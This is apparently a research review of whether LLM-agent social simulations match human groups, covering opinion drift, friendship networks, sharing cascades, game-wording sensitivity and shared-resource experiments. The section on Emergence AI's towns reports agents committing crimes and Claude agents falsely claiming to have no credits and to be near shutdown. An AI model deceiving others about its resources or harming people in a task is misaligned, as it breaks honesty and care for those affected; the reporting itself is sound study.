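A more direct approach is to remove the studies from the training text. The PIMMUR team suggests using models trained only on historical documents, such as Talkie-13B, whose developers describe it as a language model from 1930. Heider published his theory in 1946, but the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend is much older. If a model from 1930 produced balanced triads, it would have learned the tendency from writing about people rather than from Heider. If it didn't, the reason might be that it is small, so researchers would need to compare it with a modern model of the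 same size, trained on the same amount of text. They would also have to check that any later training to follow instructions had not reintroduced modern social science.

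## Whether groups of agents reproduce patterns measured in human groups

Agents may behave unlike people once they start to influence one another, even if they don't recognise the study and their prompts don't push them towards a result. Testing this requires comparing groups of agents with human groups in the same situation, but Li and Tao point out that records of how collective outcomes unfolded in real life are rarely available. Researchers have made some comparisons for opinions, friendships, the spread of posts and the language people use. Most of these comparisons tested models from 2022 to 2024, so current models may make different errors.

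### Opinions that drift towards the facts

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) simulated ten GPT-3.5 agents discussing a claim over 100 exchanges. In each exchange, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and described its current belief. A separate model scored this description from −2 (strongly against the claim) to 2 (strongly in favour). Two agents started at each of the five positions on this scale. The team tested a true and a false claim about each of 15 topics with known answers, such as the claims that global warming is real and that it is a government conspiracy.

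The agents' opinions drifted towards the truth. Their average final score was −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones. On the global-warming conspiracy, all ten agents ended at −2. In another run, all ten started as firm believers, and their average still fell to −1.3.

An invented example, based on the kinds of reply the team published, shows how one agent might change its mind. Tomas starts as a firm believer in the conspiracy:

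| Exchange | Tweet Tomas reads | His reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 |
| 1 | Rosa: the evidence for warming is overwhelming | I still suspect a hoax, but evidence matters | 1 |
| 2 | Luis: governments have lied to us before | True, but I would want to see proof | 0 |
| 3 | Marta: as a doctor, I trust the experts | I have seen no good evidence of a hoax | −1 |
| 4 | Rosa: we need to act now | The scientific consensus convinces me | −2 |

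The program adds each reply to Tomas's memory. By the fourth exchange, his prompt contains one line calling him a believer and three replies in which he expresses doubt.

But interaction between agents may explain little of this shift, because answers also tended to move towards the truth when Chuang and colleagues asked agents for their opinion ten times without letting them interact. The team concludes that the model has a built-in bias towards accurate information, and suspects that its developers trained it to refute falsehoods. Such training would explain why agents rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones. The model's knowledge can affect what an agent writes even when the agent stays in character. For example, one agent that the scoring model rated as a firm believer in the conspiracy wrote that it strongly believed in the scientific consensus on climate change.

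A standard equation for changing opinions, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, helps to describe this. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of other people's opinions and a fixed anchor:

new opinion = (1 − *s*) × average opinion of others + *s* × anchor

The anchor is usually the person's own starting opinion, in which case the group can never move outside the range of opinions it started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that this holds for some families of models but not for others, whose anchors lie elsewhere. If ten agents all start at 2 but share a hidden anchor of −2, and *s* is 0.1, their opinion after *n* rounds is −2 + 4 × 0.9^*n*. It falls below zero after seven rounds and reaches about −1.5 after twenty.

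The strength of the drift depends on the model. Chuang and colleagues report the same trends for GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, an open model, but Vicuna's average for false claims was only −0.38, compared with −1.37 for GPT-3.5 with the same kind of memory. All three models were post-trained, so the study can't show whether a base model would drift too.

Opinions stayed divided when the prompt told agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs. But as with the fake-news simulation that PIMMUR repeated, those agents may just have been following the instruction. The study also had no human groups for comparison. People sometimes change their minds when they hear good arguments, so some drift towards the truth may be realistic.

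### Partisan crowds

The same team did have human data for another experiment. In 2019, Becker, Porter and Centola had groups of Democrats and groups of Republicans estimate politically sensitive figures, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants then saw only the average estimate of others from their own party and could revise their answer twice. Both parties' estimates became more accurate.

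Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, repeated this with groups of 35 agents, each of which saw the average of four others. The table compares people with the most human-like agents, which used GPT-3.5 and detailed personas. Both measures are percentages of the correct answer:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the group's error | 33.2 | 7.6 |
| Gap between the parties, in the direction found among people | 33.4 | 5.2 |

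The agents' effects were both in the right direction but far too small. Four of the eight questions account for most of the human improvement, with an average fall of 54 points, compared with 12 for the other four. The agents' improvement shrank to 1.1 points when the team asked them to reason step by step before answering.

Even the small gap between the parties is partly due to the prompt. For questions on which people's answers differ by party, the prompt told agents which way to lean. For example, it told Republican agents that they believed Obama had done a poor job of reducing unemployment. When the personas were only "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", the gap for GPT-3.5 ran in the wrong direction despite these hints.

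Chuang and colleagues argue that the agents improved in the same way people do. A group's average gets closer to the truth if the people who are furthest off change their estimates most:

The well holds 10 days of water. Ines guesses 12 and Tomas guesses 24, so their average is 18. If each moves halfway towards the average, they guess 15 and 21, and the average is still 18. If Ines moves only a quarter of the way and Tomas three-quarters, they guess 13.5 and 19.5, and the average falls to 16.5.

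To test for this, the team correlated the size of each agent's revision with its initial error, after adjusting for how far it had been from its neighbours' average. The groups became more accurate only on questions where this correlation was positive, as it was among people.

However, the same correlation would appear if the model already encoded roughly the right answer and agents' estimates moved towards it regardless of the group, because agents that started further away would move more. Having agents make three estimates without seeing anyone else's would show how much of the improvement comes from the group.

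None of these results involved changing the model's weights. A version fine-tuned on people's answers improved about as much as people did on new questions, but only after the team discarded 30 per cent of its answers as unrealistic. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* reports that a more recent system, OpinioNet, predicted how opinions changed on real social media better than three standard equations, including Friedkin–Johnsen. Its agents represent ideological communities rather than individuals.

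### Who befriends whom

People tend to form ties with others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues looked for it in a simulated online society of 33,299 chatbots (*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, 2024). Over time, chatbots that used the same language formed communities. Among the 17,746 that wrote mostly in English, so did those that posted similar content. James He works for the company Artificial Societies, so he may have a commercial interest in the result.

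The result shows that chatbots can sort themselves by similarity, but not whether they do so as strongly as people. To find that out, researchers have to measure networks of agents and of people in the same way. The table shows four common measures for a village of 40 households with 78 friendships between them:

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Share of all possible friendships that exist | 78 of 780 pairs are friends: 0.10 |
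| Clustering | How often a household's friends are friends with each other | Ines has four friends, who form six pairs. Three of the pairs are friends: 0.50 |
| Degree | Number of friends | Ines: 4 |
| Cross-group ratio | Friendships between groups, divided by the number expected if group made no difference | 20 friendships where 40 would be expected: 0.50 |

A cross-group ratio below 1 indicates homophily. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models 50 personas matched to the American population by gender, age, race, religion and party. They tried three kinds of prompt. With the "global" prompt, the model listed all the friendships at once. With the "local" prompt, it played one persona at a time and chose friends from a list of the others. The "sequential" prompt also listed the existing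 friendships, so that each choice could influence later ones.

The team compared the results with eight real friendship networks, including groups of physicians, students and prisoners. The global networks, which the model planned as a whole, had too few friendships and too little clustering. The local and sequential networks, in which the model chose friends for one person at a time, fell within the range of the real ones on density, clustering and how well connected people were. Only the sequential networks came close to reproducing the few people with far more friends than everyone else.

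Chang and colleagues measured fit by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and simulated values. This gap averaged 0.33 for the sequential networks and 0.50 for the best classical mathematical model. A gap of 0.33 is still large. It could mean, for example, that 50 per cent of the real networks but only 17 per cent of the simulated ones fall below some level of clustering. The simulated networks also varied less than the real ones, although 30 networks built from the same 50 personas should probably vary less than eight real communities.

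The agents cared too much about politics. Chang and colleagues' eight networks contained no information about party, so they took their human figures from earlier studies. If the 40 households were split evenly between two parties, these ratios would produce the following numbers of friendships across party lines:

| | Cross-party ratio | Friendships across parties, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Party makes no difference | 1.00 | 40 |
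| Twitter users | 0.53 | 21 |
| Sequential agents | 0.34 | 14 |
| Local agents | 0.18 | 7 |

These agents used GPT-3.5, which matched the real networks best of the six models tested. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines. Twitter is also a lenient standard for a simulated village, because its users are more politically segregated than families are. On an index of how much more contact conservatives have with other conservatives than liberals have with conservatives, the sequential agents scored 0.53, Twitter users 0.40 and families 0.24.

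Giving the personas hobbies didn't reduce the emphasis on politics, because the hobbies the model wrote were political too. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5 per cent of the Democrats and 0.2 per cent of the Republicans. The agents seemed to give too little weight to race and religion. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to overrate politics from polarised text on the web. The study didn't involve fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training on real friendships would correct the imbalance.

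### How far a post travels

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can simulate either X (formerly Twitter) or Reddit with up to a million agents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used it to replay 198 real Twitter cascades, the chains of sharing that follow a post, each involving 100 to 700 users. They gave every agent a real user's profile, contacts, recent posts and typical activity at each hour of the day. A recommendation system selected the posts each agent saw, and Llama-3-8B, a small post-trained model, generated the agents' actions with no change to its weights.

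The team measured three features of each cascade. Its scale is the number of people who take part, its depth is the longest chain of sharing, and its breadth is the largest number of people at any one step. Suppose Tomas posts a rumour about the well, and Ines, Rosa and Luis share it:

| Who shares from whom | Scale | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share Tomas's post | 4 | 1 | 3 |
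| Ines shares from Tomas, Rosa from Ines, Luis from Rosa | 4 | 3 | 1 |

On average, the simulated cascades matched the real ones in scale and breadth but were too shallow. The typical error for an individual cascade was about 30 per cent. Some of this error disappears in the average, because cascades that are too large can offset ones that are too small.

Yang and colleagues blame the missing depth on their simplified recommendation system and on sparse information about ordinary users. The system captures how a famous account reaches many people at once, but not how a post then passes from friend to friend. A simulation with this flaw would probably underestimate the effect of asking ordinary users to check a story before sharing it.

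The match in scale and breadth also depends on parts of the simulation other than the language model. Posts spread much less when the team removed the recommendation system, and the simulated cascades looked less like the real ones when it replaced users' real activity patterns with constant activity. Data about real people therefore contributed to the result, even though the model wasn't trained on it.

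Yang and colleagues also repeated an experiment, published in 2013, in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave online comments an arbitrary first vote to see whether later voters would follow it. After an initial upvote, comments ended up with similar scores from agents and people. After an initial downvote, people tended to compensate by upvoting the comment, whereas agents tended to add downvotes or give fewer upvotes. Yang and colleagues conclude that people think more critically than the agents do. But people may instead want to undo a vote that seems unfair, which doesn't require judging the comment more carefully.

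The largest run, with 196 influential agents and a million ordinary ones, compared four true news stories with four false ones. The false stories led to more related posts, but there was no human comparison. The program activated each ordinary agent with a probability of 0.01 at each of 60 steps, so about 55 per cent (0.99⁶⁰) would never have acted. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that some actions in OASIS don't involve a language model. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much social behaviour a simulation contains.

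### Replies that don't sound like people

In most of these simulations, agents respond to text that other agents wrote. If this text differs from what people write, each agent is reacting to something its human counterpart would not have seen.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. When the models' prompts included only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

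Pagan and colleagues tried several ways to make the replies more human:

- Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning helped some models, especially post-trained ones, but made others easier to detect.
- Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human typically lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points.

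After all this, the classifier was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Base models were harder to detect than post-trained ones, but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than smaller models. Emotional tone and toxicity remained among the clearest differences.

The most human-looking replies were less similar in meaning to what the person had actually written. Pagan and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is identical. On Bluesky, the median was 0.36 for the model's ordinary replies, 0.51 when the team picked the one closest in meaning out of 20, and 0.32 when it picked the most human-looking. There is no human benchmark for the highest score to expect, and the same person might write something quite different on another day.

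Longer conversations give a classifier more clues about whether a model wrote them. If a classifier labels 75 per cent of single replies correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine replies is correct about 95 per cent of the time. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained a classifier on whole threads from their simulations. It identified threads by an ordinary prompted model almost every time, and threads by three of their four fine-tuned models about 95 per cent of the time.

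People miss many of these differences, but other models may not. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), more than 3,800 people and two generations of GPT models tried to tell human answers from machine ones. People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at spotting machine answers. An agent could therefore respond to features of another agent's text that a human reader wouldn't notice.

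Small differences in tone could compound over a long exchange. Suppose people answer each insult with equal hostility, while agents answer with 90 per cent as much. After ten replies, hostility between the agents would have fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of its original level, while hostility between the people would be unchanged.

This is still a guess, because Pagan and colleagues tested only single replies to human posts. Researchers could test it by replacing some of the messages in a simulation with what people wrote at the same point and checking whether the agents then choose different actions. If they don't, detectable differences in style may not matter much for a study of votes or water use.

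### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a website modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 to AI agents only. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), most of its members are also used as personal assistants, coding agents and similar tools. They post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics.

The agents on Moltbook are not trying to imitate people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) sorts their messages into themes that include identity, memory and relations with humans. Moltbook therefore shows how models behave together, but not how well they can simulate us. Some of the behaviour may also come from people, because the agents' human owners can tell them what to post, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent.

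Much of the agents' activity resembles that of human groups. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined how activity is distributed, how popularity grows and how discussions branch among about 185,000 active agents. It found many of the statistical patterns known from human communities, along with some distinctive ones. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others.

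These similarities weaken some of the evidence for simulations. If agents that are not playing people reproduce a pattern found on human websites, a simulation could reproduce it without simulating people well. The pattern may come from the website's design, or any large group of active users may produce it.

Groups of agents differ from human groups mostly in how their members treat one another. In *MoltNet*, agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and the agents rarely returned one another's emotions or engaged in real dialogue. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared six months of Moltbook with the six months after Reddit first let users create communities, in January 2008. Moltbook's communities were less coherent than Reddit's, and its members were less likely to return each other's attention.

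Attention was also uneven. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received almost half of all interactions, and that the network was at or near the extreme of the human range on many measures. But no agent stayed at the centre for long, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). In its data from the site's first weeks, 18,285 agents wrote all 1.8 million comments, an average of about 100 each.

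A fairer test of simulation would give agents the personas of early Reddit users and run them on a copy of the site. If they reciprocated as often as those users did, the low reciprocity on Moltbook would probably reflect its agents' purpose. If they didn't, the cause might be a more general weakness of the models.

### Matches, mismatches and missing data

Most of the human data come from a single platform or experiment. Researchers rarely have several human groups that started from the same position, so they can't tell how much outcomes would vary by chance. The table lists the additional data that would make each comparison more informative:

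| Pattern | Agents compared with people | Data still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Density and clustering of friendships | Reproduced | Networks that also record party, race and religion |
| Scale and breadth of cascades | Reproduced on average | Cascades more recent than the model's training text |
| Herding after an upvote | Reproduced | Votes from the people whom the agents represent |
| Political homophily | Exaggerated | Friendships among people with the same personas |
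| Herding after a downvote | Exaggerated | People's reasons for correcting a downvote |
| Improvement of partisan estimates | Right direction, too weak | Agents' repeated estimates without contact |
| Partisan gap in estimates | Right direction with detailed personas, too weak | Agents' estimates without hints about which way to lean |
| Depth of cascades | Missed | Records of which posts each user saw |
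| Emotional tone of replies | Missed | Human replies at the same point in a simulated conversation |
| Drift towards accurate consensus | Unknown | Human groups discussing the same claims |

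## Whether agents respond to changes in their environment as people do

A simulation can forecast the effect of a new fine or a different social media feed only if its agents react to the change as people would and don't react when the prompt is merely reworded.

Suppose Ines's village starts to fine anyone who draws more than two buckets, and the share of households that break the limit falls by 12 percentage points. Three models simulate the same fine, each with the personas written first as prose and then as a list:

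| | Change with prose personas | Change with list personas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −13 | −10 | −11.5 |
| Model B | −26 | +2 | −12 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model B has the best average, but its forecast depends on how the personas are written. Model C is perfectly stable because its households ignore the fine. Only Model A would be useful to the village. Most published experiments test just one of the two requirements, and few compare the agents with people.

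### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues tested the second requirement with a Prisoner's Dilemma of ten rounds. They published first results in May 2026 and a fuller analysis in October (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*). In each round, both players choose at the same time, and a player earns:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
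|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10 each. If one always defects and the other always cooperates, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 0.

The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. The team wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, aiming to keep the meaning the same, and ran 30 games with each. Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. Each player scored about 1.5 fewer points a round with the list, a loss equal to half the score from steady cooperation.

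The team also varied how the prompt described the game and presented the record of earlier rounds. The table, with figures from the October paper, gives the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Gaps marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
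| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

In May, the team reported a gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek. A researcher who checked the layouts with DeepSeek alone would have had little reason to worry about the other three models.

Games against simple programs help explain the size of the effect. In the May results, GPT-5.2 played an opponent that always cooperated, and earned 2.00 points more per round with the table layout than with the paragraph. Defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the agent must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. Defecting fitted the persona, since this opponent never retaliates. With the list, the agent earned 1.46 points less per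 round than with the table, so it cooperated about 73 per cent of the time.

The same list produced only 23 per cent cooperation when two agents played each other, presumably because each defection gave the other agent a reason to defect. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by 9 points in DeepSeek. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss most of the effect.

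The method calls for some caution. The researchers themselves judged that the three layouts mean the same thing. The program also recorded a defection whenever it could not read an agent's answer after one retry, so a layout that caused formatting errors would have lowered recorded cooperation too.

Even if the layout shifts the level of cooperation, a simulation may still correctly predict the effect of a change. A fine, for example, could reduce rule-breaking by 12 points in both a cooperative village and a quarrelsome one. But agents that already cooperate 98 per cent of the time have almost no room to improve, so adding a reward for cooperating could have almost no effect with the paragraph and a large one with the list. Ye and colleagues did not test a change of payoffs under both layouts, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

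### A hundred agents on a social network

The other simulation does change the environment. A hundred agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI, and each keeps the same opinion throughout. In each of 15 rounds, every agent has a 30 per cent chance of becoming active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts from its direct contacts and can post, repost, reply or do nothing.

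The team measured how far the agents formed an echo chamber, in which people mostly deal with others who agree with them. One measure is the share of interactions that stay within a group (opposed, neutral or in favour). The other, assortativity, adjusts this share for what chance would produce:

If 55 per cent of interactions are within a group and 40 per cent would be expected by chance, assortativity is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. It is 0 when agents ignore opinions and 1 when no agent interacts with another group.

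The May results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What changed | Assortativity | Share within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ties between like-minded agents: fewest, more, most | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46%, 54%, 54% |
| Best-connected agents: opposed, in favour | No significant difference | 69%, 76% |
| Posts in the feed: 5, 10 | 0.247, 0.277 | 54%, 57% |

Any echo chamber in a simulation should depend on who knows whom. If everyone Ines knows distrusts the water committee, she will hear and repeat different things than a woman with friends on both sides would. But the result limits what a researcher can claim, because most interactions stayed within groups only when enough of the initial ties were within groups.

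In the May analysis, neither lengthening the agents' memory from two rounds to four nor making them active more often made a significant difference. In the October analysis, activity affected both measures in all four models, and memory affected both in every model except GPT-5.2. Feed size no longer affected GPT-5.2. The October paper uses a stricter statistical procedure, but that can't explain the new effects, so it is too early to treat any of these lesser settings as harmless.

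The October paper also rewrites the agents' personas from bullet points into prose. Across the two versions, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1 per cent of the time. With prose personas, they interacted across groups more often, and assortativity fell by 0.194. In the May results, going from the fewest like-minded ties to the most had changed assortativity by 0.145. For this model, the wording of the personas apparently mattered at least as much as the number of like-minded ties.

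### An audit for simulations

To guard against this, Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS, which covers eight features of a simulation's design, such as memory, the network and who acts when, and five aspects of how that design is presented to the model, such as layout and the order of instructions. Researchers first write down their claim and decide which features should affect it. They register the variations they will try and the result that must hold across them, then run the variations and report the size of every effect.

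An audit reaches one of four verdicts on a claim: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. A robust claim survives the audit. A scope-limited claim holds only under certain realistic conditions, as with the echo chamber result, which depends on the initial ties. An implementation-sensitive claim, such as "GPT-5.2 agents learn to cooperate", depends on something that should not matter.

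The audit depends heavily on which features researchers decide should matter. Ye and colleagues class feed size as irrelevant to a claim about echo chambers, but a platform deciding whether to show users ten posts instead of five needs to know the effect of feed size. The audit also can't show whether a stable result is true of people, since even Model C in the village would pass the wording test every time.

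### Five fishers and a lake

A shared resource is a harder environment, because what each agent takes now changes what everyone can take later. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 months. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

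With a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them without reducing the stock. Slightly more is ruinous:

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the fish stock recovers fully every month and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, they take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents take all 40, so each has caught 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons.

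Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Eight other models never did. Several of them, including Llama 3 70B, emptied the lake in the first month of every run, so they always caught exactly 20 tons per agent.

Foresight seems to have been the main obstacle. On separate test questions, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time when it had to decide alone, and the models that did better on these questions also made the resource last longer. In another version, the program added a sentence giving the total amount the agents could take before stocks would decline, which extended survival by an average of four months. This sentence appeals to the moral question "what if everybody did that?", but it also gives the agents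 a limit they would otherwise have to calculate.

The agents responded to some changes in recognisably human ways. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues likewise found in laboratory experiments that groups of people managed a shared resource much better when they could talk. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, successful runs fell from eight to five. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

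GovSim also tests whether wording affects agents' behaviour, although Piatti and colleagues did not design it to do so. It has three scenarios with identical mathematics, in which agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river. The models did best in the fishing scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because agents have to track only one quantity, whereas the other scenarios involve two (sheep and grass, or widgets and pollution). People might find fishing easier too, but no people played GovSim.

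Without human groups to compare with, it's unclear what survival rate would be realistic. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can do this arithmetic easily. If current models saved the lake every time, they would not necessarily be better imitations of people, who have fished real stocks to collapse. Park's complaint that developers train models to be rational applies here.

### A basic income and a hurricane

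In 2025, a team at Tsinghua University released AgentSociety, a simulator that gives more than 10,000 agents homes, jobs and daily routines in a simulated city. The team used it to study questions closer to those governments ask. In one experiment, it introduced a universal basic income and compared the results with findings from real cash payments. In another, it introduced a hurricane and compared the results with records of people's movements during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The team reports that the simulated results agree with the real ones in both experiments.

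These experiments are more informative than most because they include human data, but almost anyone would predict that people spend more when they have more money and stay at home in a storm. Predicting how many people stay at home, which ones, and how soon they go out again would be a harder test. The hurricane also took place years before the simulation, so the model may have been trained on accounts of its effects.

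### Five towns under the same rules

The company Emergence AI varied the model across five simulated towns and kept the environment the same. Each town had ten agents, with the same roles, laws and more than 120 possible actions. Agents constantly lost energy and died when they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others that they had achieved something. Huxiu reported that the towns fared very differently.

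*Emergence World*, the company's own account, adds that the agents in the Grok town committed 183 crimes and were all dead after about four days. Those in the GPT-5-mini town committed two crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. Such neglect would be plainly wrong in a simulation of people. The company ran each set-up several times and found that the towns ended in broadly the same way each time, so the differences between them are more likely due to the model than to chance. However, it doesn't give the number of runs, and it gives figures for only one run. For the town of mixed models, the company's website gives 352 crimes, while the table in its paper adds up to 237.

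The towns are poor evidence about human behaviour because the agents were not playing people. In the paper's prompts, each agent is described as "an advanced AI agent" and told which model it runs on. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, but also describes physical violence as criminal. One role, the conflict mediator, is assigned to create "productive conflict". The crime figures therefore partly reflect how each model handles contradictory instructions. The role itself seems to explain little of the crime, though. In the mixed town, the conflict mediator committed only 3 of the 237 crimes, while two other agents running on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, committed 216.

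The mixed town also suggests that agents respond to their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The company attributes the difference to the calmer agents around them. This could be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and the all-Grok town lasted only a few days. The company also argues that Claude agents picked up bad habits from the others, but its evidence is only three crimes in 8,168 actions, compared with none in their own town.

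Claude's town behaved less well than its record suggests. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent told others it had no credits and was about to shut down when the ledger showed it had some. People under pressure lie about money too, but no group of people has lived under these rules, so there is no human rate to compare with.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In a long simulation, the agents may change as well as their environment. If an agent becomes more forgiving over a simulated year, its response to a fine in December will differ from its response in January, and the researcher needs to know whether the events of that year explain the change.

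In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes in 25 agents that search for water in a desert. All the agents run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and their characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each has a fixed profile of its values and moral limits, plus a copy that it may rewrite when it reflects. The researchers tested three levels of water use per step and ran each level three times.

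Over the nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their profiles. The largest group, with 27 limits, concerned self-deception (for example, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy"). A ruthless agent that adds a scruple may be responding to what has happened to it. But the model's training as a helpful assistant may also be overriding the persona, or seeing its original and current profiles side by side may prompt the agent to change. Ng and colleagues note that they can't separate these explanations without a version that has no personas.

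The runs also don't show whether hardship changes agents. In the first run at each level of water use, nine agents changed their profiles at the lowest level and four at each of the higher levels. Only three of the 25 agents survived at the lowest level and none at the others. Dead agents can't revise their profiles, so the lower counts don't show that scarcity makes agents more steadfast. Shortage alone probably didn't cause so many deaths. The spring supplied about 37 units of water per step, enough for all 25 agents at one unit each, 18 at two units and 12 at three. A simple program that always had the route to water survived at these settings, so many of the agents probably died because they were bad at finding water.

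The rate of change also depended on a threshold set in the program. As in Smallville, agents reflect once the importance of their new memories passes this threshold. In shorter runs, five agents revised their profiles with a threshold of 40, two with 80 and one with 150. All these figures describe what agents wrote about themselves, and Ng and colleagues did not test whether the agents then behaved differently.

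People change too, so a realistic agent should not be perfectly constant. Researchers could usefully compare agents and people by giving both the same questions and choices before and after a period in which they had similar experiences. The repeated surveys in Park and colleagues' interview study give a rough idea of how much ordinary inconsistency to expect from people.

### People react to wording too

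Defenders of simulations can reply that wording also affects people, sometimes strongly. In a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, American students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under one of two names. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one-third in the "Wall Street Game".

That gap of more than 30 points is larger than any that Ye and colleagues found when they changed the description of the game. A description with a moral tone, which called the two choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", tended to raise cooperation, but the largest gap between descriptions was 19 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Claude Haiku. The comparison is rough, because the words differ and the human figure covers only the first round. Still, the models look no more sensitive to this kind of wording than people are, and Claude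 may not react enough. Players can infer from a name like "Community Game" what others are likely to do, so agents that ignored it would be unrealistic.

The reply is less convincing for layout. A bulleted list carries no hint about the other player, and it seems very unlikely to reduce cooperation among people from 98 to 23 per cent. There is no exact human equivalent, since people don't read a description of themselves before every decision, but researchers could give people a card that describes a strategic player, as a paragraph or as a list, and ask them to play that part. If the layout changed the human cooperation rate by 5 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 75, the model's sensitivity would clearly be a fault of the simulation. The same players could also check whether the versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

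### Forecasts of real interventions

The most convincing evidence would come from forecasts of interventions that researchers have tried on people but not yet published, such as fines, bonuses, new social media feeds and limits on a shared resource. The results could not be in the model's training data, but they would already be available for comparison. The people running the simulation would register the size of each predicted effect, with a margin of error, before seeing the human data.

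The choice of interventions matters as much as their number. The set should include some that did nothing or backfired, like the fine for late parents at the Israeli day-care centres. If every fine in the set reduced the behaviour it punished, a program that always predicted a modest reduction would score well. Comparing the agents' forecasts with those of experts and simple rules would show whether the agents add anything.

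Each intervention should run on several models and with several wordings that human readers accept as equivalent, always with and without the change. Such a study would be large but not out of reach:

Testing 20 interventions on 3 models, with 4 wordings, 2 conditions and 30 runs of each combination, takes 14,400 runs. At $5 a run, Larooij and Törnberg's figure for 100 agents on a cheap model, this costs $72,000.

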